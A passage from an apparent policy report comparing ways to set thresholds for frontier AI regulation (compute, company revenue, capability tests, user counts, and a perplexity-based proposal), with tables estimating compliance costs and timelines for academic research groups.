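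Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, compare four kinds of threshold, based on the developer, the cost of training, the model's abilities and its impact once people use it. They reject general measures of company size, citing DeepSeek, as did the business groups that objected to SB 53's revenue tier, and adding that a large company in another industry may only be trying AI out. They also would not use training compute alone, and see it at most as a cheap first screen. They think tests of risk and measures of use better fit the purpose of safety law, but there is no agreement yet on which tests to trust.

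Part of the objection to regulating companies by size is that the rules would cover large companies that only experiment with AI. SB 53's compute threshold excludes these companies because they never use enough compute to reach it.

The measures also differ in what a developer must spend to find out whether a law applies.

| Measure | When the developer can know | Rough cost of finding out |
| --- | --- | --- |
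| Compute, final run only | Before training | $100 for an hour's work |
| Compute, full itemised count | Estimate before training, total afterwards | $7,300 in the example above |
| Company revenue | Before training | Almost nothing for a company, but perhaps legal advice for a university |
| Capability or risk tests | After training | About €100,000 for outside evaluation at 10^24 operations |
| Number of users | After release | Little for an online service, but perhaps impossible for a downloadable model |

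The evaluation figure is The Future Society's estimate, and running a standard benchmark would cost much less. Even so, if a thousand academic groups each trained a model, spending an hour per group calculating compute would cost $100,000 in total, while outside evaluations would cost about €100 million. Using compute as a first filter would limit the evaluations to the few groups above the threshold.

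A group that learns only after training that its model is covered has already spent its computing budget and may have no money left for compliance. It is also too late for the group to follow rules on handling the training data. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that different evaluators can reach different conclusions about the same model, so an applicant with a borderline model might have to pay for a second opinion.

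Bommasani and colleagues add that a law may have little effect if each company alone decides whether it is covered, and give an earlier AI policy in New York as an example. Outsiders with access to a model can repeat a capability test, but to check how much compute was used, they need records from whoever runs the machines, which for a university is often the university itself.

### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

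In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that lies between compute and capability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it in shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen:

perplexity = e^loss

The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. Lower values mean better predictions.

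The loss of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The models began to produce major results in mathematics when the loss reached about 0.76, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Under the proposal, companies would not cross an agreed limit until their methods for monitoring AI behaviour reached a set milestone.

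Perplexity reflects improvements in algorithms, which compute does not capture. For this reason, a commenter from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, called perplexity much better than compute alone, though perhaps not exactly the right measure (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December that the two companies' figures are not comparable because each tests its models on its own private code. He also gave the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which have the same loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. The scores differ because o1 had more training after the stage that perplexity measures. Kaplan warned that a cap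 on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

The objection is convincing against using perplexity as the only limit. A compute threshold that counts only pretraining has the same gap, so the objection is not a reason to prefer it.

The test itself would cost a university almost nothing. Running a 70-billion-parameter model over ten million tokens takes about 1.4 × 10^18 operations, or one hour on an H100. But somebody would have to keep a common set of test text secret, since a developer could train on it if it leaked, and universities would need access to whoever held it. A university also wouldn't know its result until after pretraining, although it could forecast it from smaller runs.

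### Fixed, rising and regulator-set thresholds

Researchers would reach a limit on perplexity or capability sooner than a fixed compute threshold, because better algorithms as well as cheaper chips would bring them closer to that limit. The table shows when an academic project with a $5 million computing budget would reach each kind of limit, assuming that computing prices halve every two years and that better algorithms halve the operations needed every nine months.

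| Threshold | Computing cost today | When the $5 million project reaches it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed at 10^25 operations | $12.5 million | 2.6 years |
| Fixed at 10^26 operations | $125 million | 9 years |
| Fixed at the ability that 10^26 operations buys today | $125 million | 2.5 years |
| 10^26 operations, raised as prices fall | $125 million | Never |
| One-tenth of the largest run so far | $62.5 million | Never, while the largest runs keep growing about fivefold a year |

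A threshold set in "effective compute" would work like the limit on ability. Effective compute adjusts the number of operations for better algorithms, much as economists adjust prices for inflation, so the threshold in actual operations would fall each year. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that there is no agreed way to calculate effective compute.

Rising thresholds protect researchers the most but do the least for safety. If a law doubled its threshold every two years, a developer could stay just below the threshold after four years while using four times as many operations as now, each about 40 times as effective. The law would not cover the resulting model, which would be equivalent to one trained today with 160 times the original threshold.

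Kumar and Manning examine thresholds tied to the largest training run so far. They expect 14 to 16 new models a year to fall within a factor of ten of that run, a steady number that a regulator could plan for. They note that whether this works better than a fixed threshold depends on whether danger comes from a model's absolute scale or from its lead over other models. Developers would need to know the size of the largest run, which companies often keep secret, so the regulator would have to publish the threshold, perhaps every three months.

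Regulators can consider factors that no formula includes. Heim and Koessler would raise a threshold if models above it proved harmless or if it began to burden smaller organisations, and lower it if algorithms improved. They would also consider how many people want to misuse AI and how well society can cope with an attack. The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold, while the FRONTIER Act would allow only increases.

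For researchers, the danger of a flexible threshold is that it could be lowered in the middle of a project. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that Congress could let an agency change a threshold first and take comments afterwards. A group with a three-year grant might then be covered in its second year, with no money budgeted for compliance. Exempting projects that already had funding would prevent this, but it would delay covering some of them.

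Frequent revisions also create work for organisations that remain below the threshold. Casper and colleagues suggest reviewing standards every three or six months. If five hundred universities repeated the $1,000 legal check from the Commerce example after every quarterly revision, together they would spend $2 million a year. A regulator could avoid most of that cost by promising never to lower the threshold below a stated floor.
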